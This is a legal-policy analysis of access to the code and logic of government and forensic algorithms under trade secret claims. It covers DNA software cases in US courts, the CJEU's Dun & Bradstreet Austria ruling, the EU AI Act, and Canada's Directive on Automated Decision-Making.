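Many scholars think disclosure is a poor remedy because trade secret law prevents it and most people could not understand the code anyway. Bloch-Wehba answers that most government algorithms are not yet that sophisticated, and that the main obstacles are the result of privatisation and automation. A statistician with the code and the data could have checked EVAAS, for example.

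In Houston, however, the school district refused repeated requests under Texas's Public Information Act, saying that the information was a trade secret and that the district did not have it. The second reason would still apply if Texas abolished its trade secret exemption. Italy's 2023 procurement law addresses this problem by requiring public bodies to obtain the source code when they buy automated tools.

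The Supreme Court widened the exemption for business information in the federal Freedom of Information Act in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much individual stores received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

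To shield information from disclosure, a company must actually keep it private. The journalist Miranda Spivack therefore goes too far in *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets* when she writes that a company now only has to label information "confidential". But a vendor that withholds its code even from its customers could easily show that it keeps the code private. The agency must still reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, which is a separate requirement.

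The federal act does not bind states or school districts, whose own laws can produce different results. Spivack describes how the non-profit Jobs to Move America used California's law to investigate a bus manufacturer with a $500 million public contract. The company claimed its wage records were trade secrets. After more than 18 months in court, the group obtained many of them and found that many workers had earned no more than $17 an hour early in the contract, although the company had promised jobs paying up to nearly $50. The company later paid $7 million to settle a fraud complaint without admitting wrongdoing. The case did not involve an algorithm, but it supports Bloch-Wehba's point that outsiders can uncover what the affected people might never have been able to prove.

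In Connecticut, a Yale Law School clinic asked the state's administrative services department how it bought, used and assessed algorithms for hiring state employees and contractors. After months, the department refused to answer, citing trade secrets, according to an article by a clinic member in CT Mirror. The refusal seems too broad. The formula may be a secret, but testing it for bias is the government's own conduct, and the department could probably say whether it did so without revealing how the software works. Open records matter particularly here because a rejected applicant would have a weaker due process claim than Houston's teachers, since people generally have no property right in a job they don't yet have.

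Legislatures can remove the trade secret defence in advance. The same article cites an Idaho law that bars the builders and users of pretrial risk assessment tools from claiming trade secret protection. But the law covers only pretrial tools, so a similar one in Connecticut would not have helped the clinic.

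## DNA software in US courts: expert inspection under secrecy orders

The Houston teachers' expert had only partial access to SAS's system and could not reproduce the teachers' scores. In some criminal cases, however, American judges have ordered the release of a program's full source code to defence experts under a protective order. Two such orders concerned software that analyses mixed DNA samples. New York City owned the first program, and an expert found an undisclosed change in it. The second, TrueAllele, belongs to a company that fought to keep its code secret.

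### From a mixed sample to a ratio

A crime laboratory measures DNA at a limited number of places, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. If a stain comes from one person, an analyst can compare its alleles directly with the suspect's. DNA from a gun that several people have handled is much harder to analyse. Their alleles overlap, the test can miss some when there is little DNA, and stray fragments can add others. Often nobody knows how many people touched the gun.

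Probabilistic genotyping software deals with such mixtures by calculating a likelihood ratio. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, give the formula:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA data. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that he did not and an unknown person did. The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies them. Here is an invented example with three loci:

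| Locus | Probability of the data if he contributed | Probability if he did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.0012 | 0.00006 | 20 |

Loci A and B point towards the suspect, while C points away from him. Overall, the data are 20 times more probable if he contributed than if he did not. A ratio below 1 would favour the defence. New York's laboratory described a ratio of 10 to 100 as "moderate" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, 100 to 1,000 as "strong" and anything higher as "very strong".

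The probability that the suspect contributed depends on the other evidence as well as the ratio, so a ratio of 20 does not mean he is 20 times more likely to have contributed than not. If the other evidence put the chance that he contributed at 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 20 would raise it to about 2 per cent.

### The function in New York's program

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010. A state commission approved it based on the office's own validation study, which tested 439 mixtures of DNA from known people. For more than five years the office refused to let defence experts examine the program, even under a protective order. Between 2011 and 2017 the office used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations.

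In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to give a defence team the code under a protective order. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who examined it, found a function that the office had not disclosed. At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the sample's alleles in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97 per cent in any group, the program left that locus out without telling the user.

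A match at such a locus is weak evidence against a suspect, because almost anyone's alleles would match. But if the suspect's alleles are missing from it, that is good evidence in his favour, and FST discarded that evidence too. In the invented example, a program that left out locus C would raise the ratio from 20 to 200, changing the support from "moderate" to "strong".

The office took FST offline soon after introducing it in April 2011 and brought it back in June with changes, including a new function that it did not report to the commission. An assistant director later said the change "did not affect the methodology of the program". But the function contradicted the method the office had described in sworn testimony and in journals, and it meant that the validation study had tested a different version from the one apparently used in criminal cases.

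The experts' findings were also confidential at first. The news organisation ProPublica, with a Yale Law School clinic, asked the court to release them. Digital.NYC carried ProPublica's report that Judge Valerie Caproni had lifted the protective order and that the code was online.

Publication allowed Matthews and colleagues, including Adams, to run FST with and without the function. The function affected 104 of the office's 439 test mixtures. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, and concluded that the function skewed results towards wrongly including non-contributors.

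Their tables give weaker support for that conclusion. For the lowest of FST's four population ratios, the one the laboratory reported, the tables show 23 wrong inclusions in 28,000 comparisons both with and without the function. The function wrongly implicated some people and cleared about as many others. The researchers found no sign that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants. Still, a defendant whom the change implicated had no way of knowing about it, and the commission had no chance to ask for a new validation study.

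After it had to produce the code, the office announced that it would phase out FST, but disputes over old results continued. In *People v Burrus* (2023), a defendant asked a Brooklyn court to exclude FST evidence.

### Pickett and the company's terms

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a ruling by the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court, arose from a shooting in Jersey City in April 2017. Two men fired into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Pickett and another man nearby and found two guns and a ski mask along their escape routes. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the guns were unsuitable for that method. The state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company, whose TrueAllele program linked Pickett to one of the guns.

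New Jersey's criminal courts then admitted new scientific evidence only if it had gained general acceptance in its field. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days at a hearing on that question. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code. The company offered an inspection on strict terms, and the defence proposed a protective order of its own:

| | Company's first offer | Defence's proposal |
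|---|---|---|
| Inspection | At a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on video | On a stand-alone computer from the company, with any software the expert needed |
| Notes | By hand, and handed over to the company | Inspection notes, excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Who could inspect | A defence expert with no commercial, research or employment interest in competing software | No one who developed, or had a commercial or employment interest in, competing software |
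| Penalty for a breach | $1,000,000 automatically | Civil and criminal sanctions |

The company later gave up its claim to the expert's notes, and the state offered to hold the inspection at the prosecutor's office. But the state still insisted on handwritten notes and on the automatic $1,000,000 liability, even for a careless mistake, backed by $3,000,000 of insurance. Adams, who was also Pickett's expert, said he needed to run the code and discuss it with specialists in other fields. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

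Perlin argued that reading the code would be pointless. It had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematics, which would take about eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. He also said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and would find the code valuable. Defendants could test TrueAllele online, and Cybergenetics had published its method. In June 2020 the trial judge refused to order disclosure on the defence's terms.

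### Why the appeal court ordered access

The Appellate Division reversed that decision on 3 February 2021. It ordered the release of the code and the records of its testing, faults and changes under a protective order, and left the detailed terms to the trial judge. Defendants must show a particular need for such material, and the court found that Pickett had done so.

The judges' main concern was that nobody independent had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The state relied on 36 validation studies by Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both. Journals had published seven of them, and Perlin was an author of six. According to Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. The inspection of FST had exposed the same weakness.

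Eighteen courts had already refused to order an independent examination of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards", because later courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling that itself relied on two studies co-written by Perlin. They also noted that a likelihood ratio is unusually hard to check from outside. A blood test can show whether a breathalyser is accurate, but no second measurement gives the correct ratio for a stain on a gun.

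The court agreed that the code was a trade secret, but found the company's terms excessive. A model order for patent cases in northern California lets experts print parts of the code and includes no financial penalty, even though the parties in those cases may be direct competitors. Perlin's estimate that reading the code by eye would take eight and a half years also counted against the state. If he was right, an expert with only pen and paper could not review it properly.

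Writing for the state's attorney general in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, Schwartz argued that the court had misunderstood how experts find errors. The court had cited faults in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. Schwartz quotes a rebuttal in which STRmix (2021) said its developers found three of the software's 14 coding errors by investigating odd results in use and the other 11 through parallel calculations. Outside experts had inspected the code three times and missed errors.

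This is good evidence that reading code cannot replace testing, although a company defending its product has an interest in calling the errors minor. Schwartz goes too far in saying that code review has never uncovered an error in such software. Adams found FST's undisclosed function by reading the code, which is a counterexample unless a deliberate change does not count as an error.

### After the ruling

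New Jersey's Supreme Court suspended the order on 4 March 2021 so the state could seek permission to appeal. Schwartz reports that within a month of the ruling, defence lawyers had cited it in two requests for software unrelated to DNA.

Meanwhile, a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that the defence teams in the two cases could at first only read the code on an iPad and take notes with pen and paper. They later won an electronic copy that they could run and test.

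The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for a region that includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, took a different view in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026). Police had found a gun in Anderson's home, and TrueAllele linked him to DNA on it with a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson wanted the source code, but the court ruled in March that TrueAllele was reliable enough without its disclosure. Forensic's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a column by Perlin, quotes the court's refusal to authorise a "fishing expedition" through the code. The defence could have tested the program but had not.

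The two courts applied different rules. Federal judges consider a method's testability, error rate, peer review and technical standards as well as its general acceptance. The courts also disagreed about whose acceptance matters. The New Jersey court included the views of computer scientists, who expect someone to examine the code, while the Third Circuit looked only to forensic geneticists. The Third Circuit's ruling does not bind New Jersey's state courts on state law.

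Perlin also describes a useful alternative to inspection. Cybergenetics ran the data from Anderson's gun through five publicly available programs, and all five linked him to it. This makes it less likely that a coding error in TrueAllele created the link. But the ratios ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a factor of about ten billion. New York's laboratory would have called all five results "very strong". In a closer case, such differences could decide which side the evidence favours.

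### What a protective order costs

Experts found the hidden function in FST while its code was still confidential, which shows that inspection under a protective order can work as an audit. But in Pickett's case the parties postponed the oral argument at least seven times while they tried to agree on terms, and the appeal court ruled 22 months after Perlin testified.

Few people have the knowledge of software, statistics and genetics needed for these inspections, so the same experts appear repeatedly. According to the *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021), Adams had inspected both FST and STRmix under protective orders. Poor defendants can rarely pay for such an inspection. Pickett had the state's public defender and the support of several national organisations, but most defendants don't have that help.

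The worst effect of secrecy orders may be that an expert who finds an error can tell the court and the defence team, but usually not the next defendant. In New York, people with FST results in their own cases could not read the experts' full findings until a news organisation went to court. Judges could reduce this problem by letting experts publish their conclusions without the code. A company could still ask the judge to remove details that would help a competitor.

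The expert also examines a single version on behalf of a single defendant. After the next update, someone may have to start again.

### Does secrecy pay for innovation?

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all, because it lets its holder withhold even relevant evidence. Without the privilege, a judge could still reject irrelevant requests and use a protective order to prevent leaks. Wexler also points out that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking business information unfairly, and defendants are seldom competitors. A murder defendant, for example, would want to inspect DNA software to challenge the evidence.

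New Jersey's law is less favourable to defendants. It recognises the privilege unless secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice, and the Appellate Division made Pickett show why he needed the code before granting him access. In Wisconsin, however, the court let a company keep the weights behind Loomis's risk score secret.

Vendors reply that secrecy lets them invest in better forensic tools. Cybergenetics says that before TrueAllele, laboratories could not interpret most mixed samples, and that releasing its code publicly "can wreck an innovative company". Its work has also helped defendants, and Perlin credits it with helping to exonerate more than 15 innocent men. If secrecy made that investment possible, weakening it could deprive innocent people of a way to clear their names.

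Moore (2017), in *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice*, explains that software firms like trade secret protection because it requires no application, it can last indefinitely, and American law does not allow patents on abstract mathematical formulas. TrueAllele does not quite fit this explanation, because Cybergenetics has patented the program and keeps only its code secret. Competitors may still learn something from the code, but the company does not depend on secrecy alone.

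The available evidence suggests that vendors can survive confidential inspection. STRmix offers defence experts its code under a non-disclosure agreement and remains a major competitor. Cybergenetics is still in business five years after the 2021 orders, and says in *Appellate Decisions* (2026) that judges have admitted TrueAllele's results more than fifty times after challenges. Matthews and colleagues note that such a record is an advantage over newcomers, because a rival with the same code would still have to persuade the courts. People also develop such software without keeping the code secret, as with the public programs that Perlin tested, though some of these may rely on university or government funding that a company cannot expect.

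None of this shows how much companies would invest if judges routinely published their code. Vendors have some reason to worry, because Caproni lifted the protective order in the FST case after the experts had reported serious problems. But the city owned FST and did not depend on selling it. A judge who unsealed a company's code would take away something of commercial value, and would need to explain why publishing the expert's findings was not enough.

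The proposed Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would stop trade secret claims from blocking a defendant's access to evidence, and would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for testing forensic software. Representative Mark Takano introduced versions of the bill in Congress in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none became law.

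## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: who weighs a trade secret in the EU

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a bad risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, and the agency claimed the method was a trade secret. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that such an agency must give the person an explanation and may not rule on its own claim to secrecy. Whereas the American rulings on teachers' scores and DNA software relied on due process and the rules of criminal trials, this ruling relies on data protection law, which binds public bodies as well as companies.

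### A refusal over €10 a month

The customer, called CK in the CJEU's judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), complained to the Austrian data protection authority under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The authority ordered the agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to give her this information. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

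Dun & Bradstreet Austria had told the customer that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit. This hardly explained why the phone company thought she could not afford €10 a month. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by neither explaining the logic behind its assessment nor giving adequate reasons why it could not.

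CK had won, but the agency gave her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough. She sued again, and this time the Administrative Court in Vienna had to specify what the agency must hand over. Its expert listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
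- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check the agency's account. Checking one person's score required other people's data, the same problem Houston's teachers had faced. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this material CK could have.

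### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which differs between language versions of the regulation. The Dutch text requires useful information, the Romanian relevant information and the Spanish significant information, while the English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other.

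The regulation lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view of it. The judges reasoned that people cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision, and concluded that the regulation grants "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced its result.

The agency therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data clearly enough for her to understand which data it used, however complex the system is. The word "actually" matters because the score she received contradicted the rating that had lost her the contract. If the Vienna court confirmed the discrepancy, the agency would have to explain it. She could also obtain the real credit profile under her ordinary right to see her own data.

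The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a simple explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either.

Suppose an agency starts everyone at 40 points, adds 3 for each year at their current address, up to ten years, and adds 10 for anyone aged 30 or over. The pass mark is 60. A woman of 28 who moved two years ago scores 46. The agency could tell her that she would have passed with seven years at the same address, but would still have failed if she had been 30. She could then check whether it had the right moving date, or object that a recent move is a poor reason to refuse a €10 contract.

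Such an explanation would have exposed the reversed signs in Idaho's care budgets almost at once, because a disabled man would have learned that needing help with feeding had lowered his budget. It would have helped Houston's teachers less, because they also needed other pupils' data. The person receiving an explanation also has to trust that it matches the real calculation, and CK had good reason not to.

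Explanations can also reveal part of a secret. In the invented example, a competitor who collected the explanations given to a few dozen refused customers could probably work out the whole rule. A model with hundreds of interacting factors would be much harder to reconstruct, so the risk is greatest for simple scores, which are also the easiest to explain.

### Who decides what the person may see

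The regulation's preamble says that access should not harm trade secrets or the copyright in software, but that this should not lead to a refusal of all information. The EU's trade secrets directive says that it should not affect people's right to see their personal data. Neither text says how much a company may withhold. The CJEU decided who must determine this in each case, but did not set a general limit.

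If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The CJEU took this procedure from its 2023 ruling on personal data in court proceedings, which allowed a judge to examine the data and release all, some or none of it to the other side.

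Austrian law denied access "as a rule" where access would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a provision, even though "as a rule" left room for exceptions, because a member state may not decide in advance the result of a weighing that must be done case by case.

This procedure does fairly little harm to the owner of a secret. Data protection officials have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave office, and a company with a genuine secret can still persuade them to protect it. The person affected benefits mainly because someone without a commercial interest checks the company's claim. The official's role is close to that of a third-party auditor, but the official checks one explanation for one person, not whether the scoring is accurate in general.

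The CJEU's ruling also gives the affected person less than the New Jersey court gave Pickett, whose own expert was to inspect the DNA software. CK might have to rely on an official or a judge who has seen material she has not. The Vienna court had asked what rights a person keeps in that situation, but the CJEU did not list any. It set no deadline for handing over the material and did not say what should happen if an authority has nobody who can assess a statistical model. Delay is a danger, since more than five years passed between CK's victory in 2019 and the CJEU's ruling.

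### What the ruling means for public bodies

The right to an explanation is the same whether a credit agency or a benefits office makes the decision. The duty to explain falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, so a public body cannot just reply that a company wrote its program. But unless its contract with the company gives it access to the information, the public body may have nothing to give the judge. Data protection authorities can demand information from controllers and from firms that process data for them, but a company that only licenses software to a public body may be neither.

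The right is also limited to decisions that a computer makes alone, or nearly alone. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. Software's advice to a government office would presumably count too if the office almost always follows it. It would not count if an official genuinely weighs it against other evidence, and the person affected would then have to rely on national law to get reasons for the decision.

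Governments can restrict the right by law, for example to protect tax collection or social security, if the restriction is proportionate and preserves the essence of the right. Police and prosecutors fall under a separate EU directive when they investigate crime. So the ruling does not guarantee an explanation to everyone affected by a government algorithm.

The largest gap in this right is that it excludes people and groups whom the decision does not affect. Civio could not have used it to examine BOSCO, because the program had made no decision about Civio. CK can learn why the agency rated her badly, but not whether it also rates most people in her district badly.

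Groups also have trouble getting into court. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares how different legal systems would treat an association of unemployed people that wants to join a benefit recipient's lawsuit and see the code of a fraud detection program. British and Chinese courts would probably turn it away, and German courts admit such groups only in a few fields, such as environmental law. An Italian court might accept the association if it showed an interest distinct from the recipient's. The GDPR lets a non-profit complain on behalf of someone who asks it to, but that person must first suspect that something is wrong.

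### Access under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives regulators a larger role, without requiring a refused applicant to complain first. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to decide whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The Act divides access to information about these systems among the public, regulators and the people affected.

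The supplier must register the system in a public EU database, with its purpose and a short description of the data it uses and how it operates. A public authority must also register its own use there before it starts using the system. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

A public authority must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will supervise the system and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. The authority sends the results to the national regulator and puts a summary in the database. A journalist can therefore find out that a system exists and what risks the authority expected, but cannot see the code.

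Regulators get much more, including full access to the supplier's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, as far as their work requires it. They can obtain the source code on a reasoned request, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies with the Act and have exhausted tests and checks of the data and documents or found them insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also obtain documentation and, if it is not enough, ask the regulator to organise tests.

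Asking for the code last is reasonable for errors that testing reveals, like those in STRmix. But testing could miss a change like the hidden one in New York's DNA program, and a regulator whose tests had found nothing odd would struggle to justify asking for the code.

Officials must keep what they learn confidential, including source code and other trade secrets. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules largely address the supplier's fear that competitors will learn its secrets. They also mean the public will often have to trust the regulator's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

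A public authority must tell people when it uses a high-risk AI system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right also applies when an official made the final decision, which partly fills the gap in the GDPR. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

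Unlike the CJEU's ruling, the Act lets any person or organisation complain to the regulator if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, even if the system has not affected them. Civio could complain about a benefits model, though it would have no right to read the regulator's file.

These duties will not apply to many government programs. Software that only applies fixed rules, like BOSCO, probably does not count as AI under the Act. De Bellis also argues that an exception for detecting financial fraud takes tax and welfare fraud tools out of the high-risk category. This argument is doubtful for welfare tools, because the exception belongs to the entry on credit scoring, while a separate entry covers systems that authorities use to reclaim benefits.

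The duties are also some way off. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, notes that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act. The resulting 2026 amendments changed the dates:

| Systems | Date by which the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as deciding on benefits | 2 December 2027 |
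| AI built into products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already on the market when the rules start to apply | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so applicants can probably make little use of it before December 2027. Until then, the GDPR and national law remain their main tools.

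### One refused licence in eleven legal systems

National laws differ a good deal on whether an applicant can see a supplier's code. A study published in the Italian Journal of Public Law in 2026 compared them by asking experts how the same invented cases would end in their own legal systems. (The Austrian view on recruitment software, mentioned in connection with Italy's teacher transfers, comes from the same study.)

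Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, explains that scholars of private law have used this method since the 1990s. The cases contain enough detail to make experts consider court rulings, official practice and politics as well as statutes. This can reveal that two countries with very different laws reach the same result. The team wrote seven cases and six general questions for experts on seven EU member states, the EU itself, the United Kingdom, China and the United States. The experts discussed the cases at a workshop in Rome in April 2024, and the team revised them so that each could in theory arise in every system.

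In one case, a Ms Tramp applies to her local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps at a kiosk. An AI program assesses the area's population, traffic and economy, along with her personal and professional circumstances, and recommends refusing the licence. The authority refuses it, saying only that granting it would be against the public interest. It also refuses to let her see the program, and she challenges both refusals in court.

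The answers appear in *Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), a chapter in which a different expert or pair of experts writes about each system:

| Legal system | Would she get the code? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Only if it is in the case file | The authority owes her clear reasons, which do not require the code |
| China | Perhaps | The court would weigh the public interest against the trade secret |
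| Estonia | Probably | The government would probably have published it already |
| EU institutions | Perhaps | The court could order access, or at least an explanation |
| France | Yes | The law treats the code as an administrative document |
| Germany | Probably not | The authority must explain the deciding factors instead |
| Italy | Yes | She has a direct interest, and the supplier's confidentiality does not count |
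| Netherlands | Not necessarily | She gets the data and choices specific to her case, and must ask for more |
| Spain | Unclear | The expert wrote before the Supreme Court's BOSCO ruling |
| United Kingdom | Uncertain | The court could order disclosure but would hesitate to harm the supplier |
| United States | Probably not, if a company wrote it | Trade secret law would probably prevail |

The experts agreed much more about the licence itself. Nearly all thought the refusal was unlawful because the authority had given no real reasons, so Ms Tramp could win without seeing any code. She might still not get her kiosk. A Dutch court, for example, could annul the refusal but leave its effects in place if the authority supplied good reasons during the case.

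Conticelli and Ferrari Zumbini interpret the study's answers on code differently. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, finds that views diverge on private companies' code, but that legal systems restricting access to it tend to require an explanation of the program's logic instead. Ferrari Zumbini concludes that the prevailing solution puts transparency ahead of trade secrets when people's rights are at stake. The kiosk case fits Conticelli's reading better, because only the French and Italian experts gave a clear yes, and the Estonian expert expected a publicly available program rather than a company's secret. Ferrari Zumbini's conclusion is more convincing if transparency means explaining the program rather than disclosing its code.

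These answers are predictions, and some are based on little experience. The German experts say no court there has yet decided whether disclosing code would satisfy the duty to give reasons. Chinese law gives people a right to information about automated decisions, but Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had obtained information about a government algorithm through the courts.

The American answer, from Catherine Sharkey and Caterina Barrena Hyneman, may be too pessimistic. It relies on the Loomis case, in which the secret risk score made little or no difference to the sentence. But De Bellis describes a 2023 ruling in the dispute over Idaho's care budgets. A federal court held that the state had violated due process by withholding information about its assessment tool on trade secret grounds. Ms Tramp, though, would probably have a weaker claim as a new applicant than someone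 already receiving care.

The experts also finished their reports at the end of 2024, shortly before the CJEU's ruling, and only the Italian and American reports were updated. Since the ruling, applicants in all seven EU countries have had the same minimum right to demand an explanation if the program effectively made the decision and used their personal data. An authority or court must examine any claim to secrecy. National differences over code now matter less to someone like Ms Tramp, but they still matter to journalists and watchdogs, who cannot rely on that right.

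Gordon Anthony, who wrote the British answer, warns that the company might have to join the case and that the judge might hear much of it in private, without Ms Tramp. That would protect the secret but raise serious questions about open justice and her ability to argue her side. The same difficulty could arise under the CJEU's procedure.

The German experts offer a way to avoid this. German law bars full automation where an authority has discretion, but they considered what would happen if it were allowed. If the program's design prevented the authority from giving reasons, they expect the court would order a new decision and forbid the authority to use the program in making it. Judge Smith took much the same view in Houston. The company would keep its secret, and the authority would have to decide on the kiosk without the company's software.

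## Canada's directive: audit rights written into contracts

Canada's federal government tries to deal with suppliers' secrets before it buys software, whereas courts in Austria, Italy and the United States had to deal with them after software had affected someone. Canada's rules tell departments to take legal advice while a system is still an idea, to publish an assessment of its likely effects, and to keep the right to let outsiders examine a supplier's software.

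These rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, introduced it in 2019 as an internal policy for departments rather than an act of parliament. New systems have had to comply since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest amendments to 24 June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks under Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems.

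### Which systems must comply

The directive applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, meaning decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is covered if it produces a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive is therefore broader than the European right to an explanation that the Austrian phone customer relied on, which covers only decisions that a computer makes alone or nearly alone. The directive also covers software that isn't AI, as long as it replaces or assists human judgment.

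About 97 federal institutions have to comply. The rules apply to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones they have significantly changed. The directive does not cover the tax agency or the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems, although, according to the guide, departments should still follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

A less obvious exclusion covers programs that automate calculations or "implement straightforward criteria as defined in laws or regulations". The guide's example is a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age limit. An age check doesn't need a long questionnaire, but Colorado's benefits system was also supposed to implement criteria set by law, and its code got many of them wrong. Robodebt's designers could have described income averaging as a calculation. A department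 that misreads the law may therefore also wrongly conclude that the directive doesn't apply.

### From answers to a level

Before launching a system, a department must complete an impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system's likely effects. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about the data and about the effects on people account for almost two-thirds of the risk points.

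The department's share of the 169 points determines the level. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, for example by consulting affected groups and keeping audit trails, it can take 15 per cent off its risk score. The 2023 text of the directive attaches these duties to the four levels, which the 2025 amendments kept:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
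| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Share of risk points | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and documentation | Notice and documentation |
| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | A human | A human |
| Special approval before launch | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

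A department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of getting an expert review. The reviewer at Levels II and III may be a government expert or a paid contractor, so the review is not necessarily an independent audit.

The discount for mitigation can change these duties considerably. A system that scores 95 risk points, or 56 per cent, is at Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48 per cent, which moves the system to Level II, where the software may make the final decision. Rewarding good safeguards makes sense, but this discount lets a department drop one of the most important ones, a human final decision, on the basis of answers the department itself supplies.

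The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which for a risk question means the lowest risk. If a supplier won't say whether its model keeps learning after launch, the system could get a lower rating because the department doesn't know. Assigning the highest score instead would give the department a reason to find out.

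### One assessment in practice

Employment and Social Development Canada uses a machine learning model in employment insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. The model identifies claims that a recalculation would not change, presumably so that officers can spend their time on the others. In its published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department said that the system analyses large data sets to categorise and triage cases, and that officers do the recalculation if a claimant asks about the file.

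The answers produced 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The department appears to have used an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, with maximums of 126 and 46:

- 30 of 126 risk points is 24 per cent, which is Level I;
- 29 of 46 mitigation points is 63 per cent, too low for the discount.

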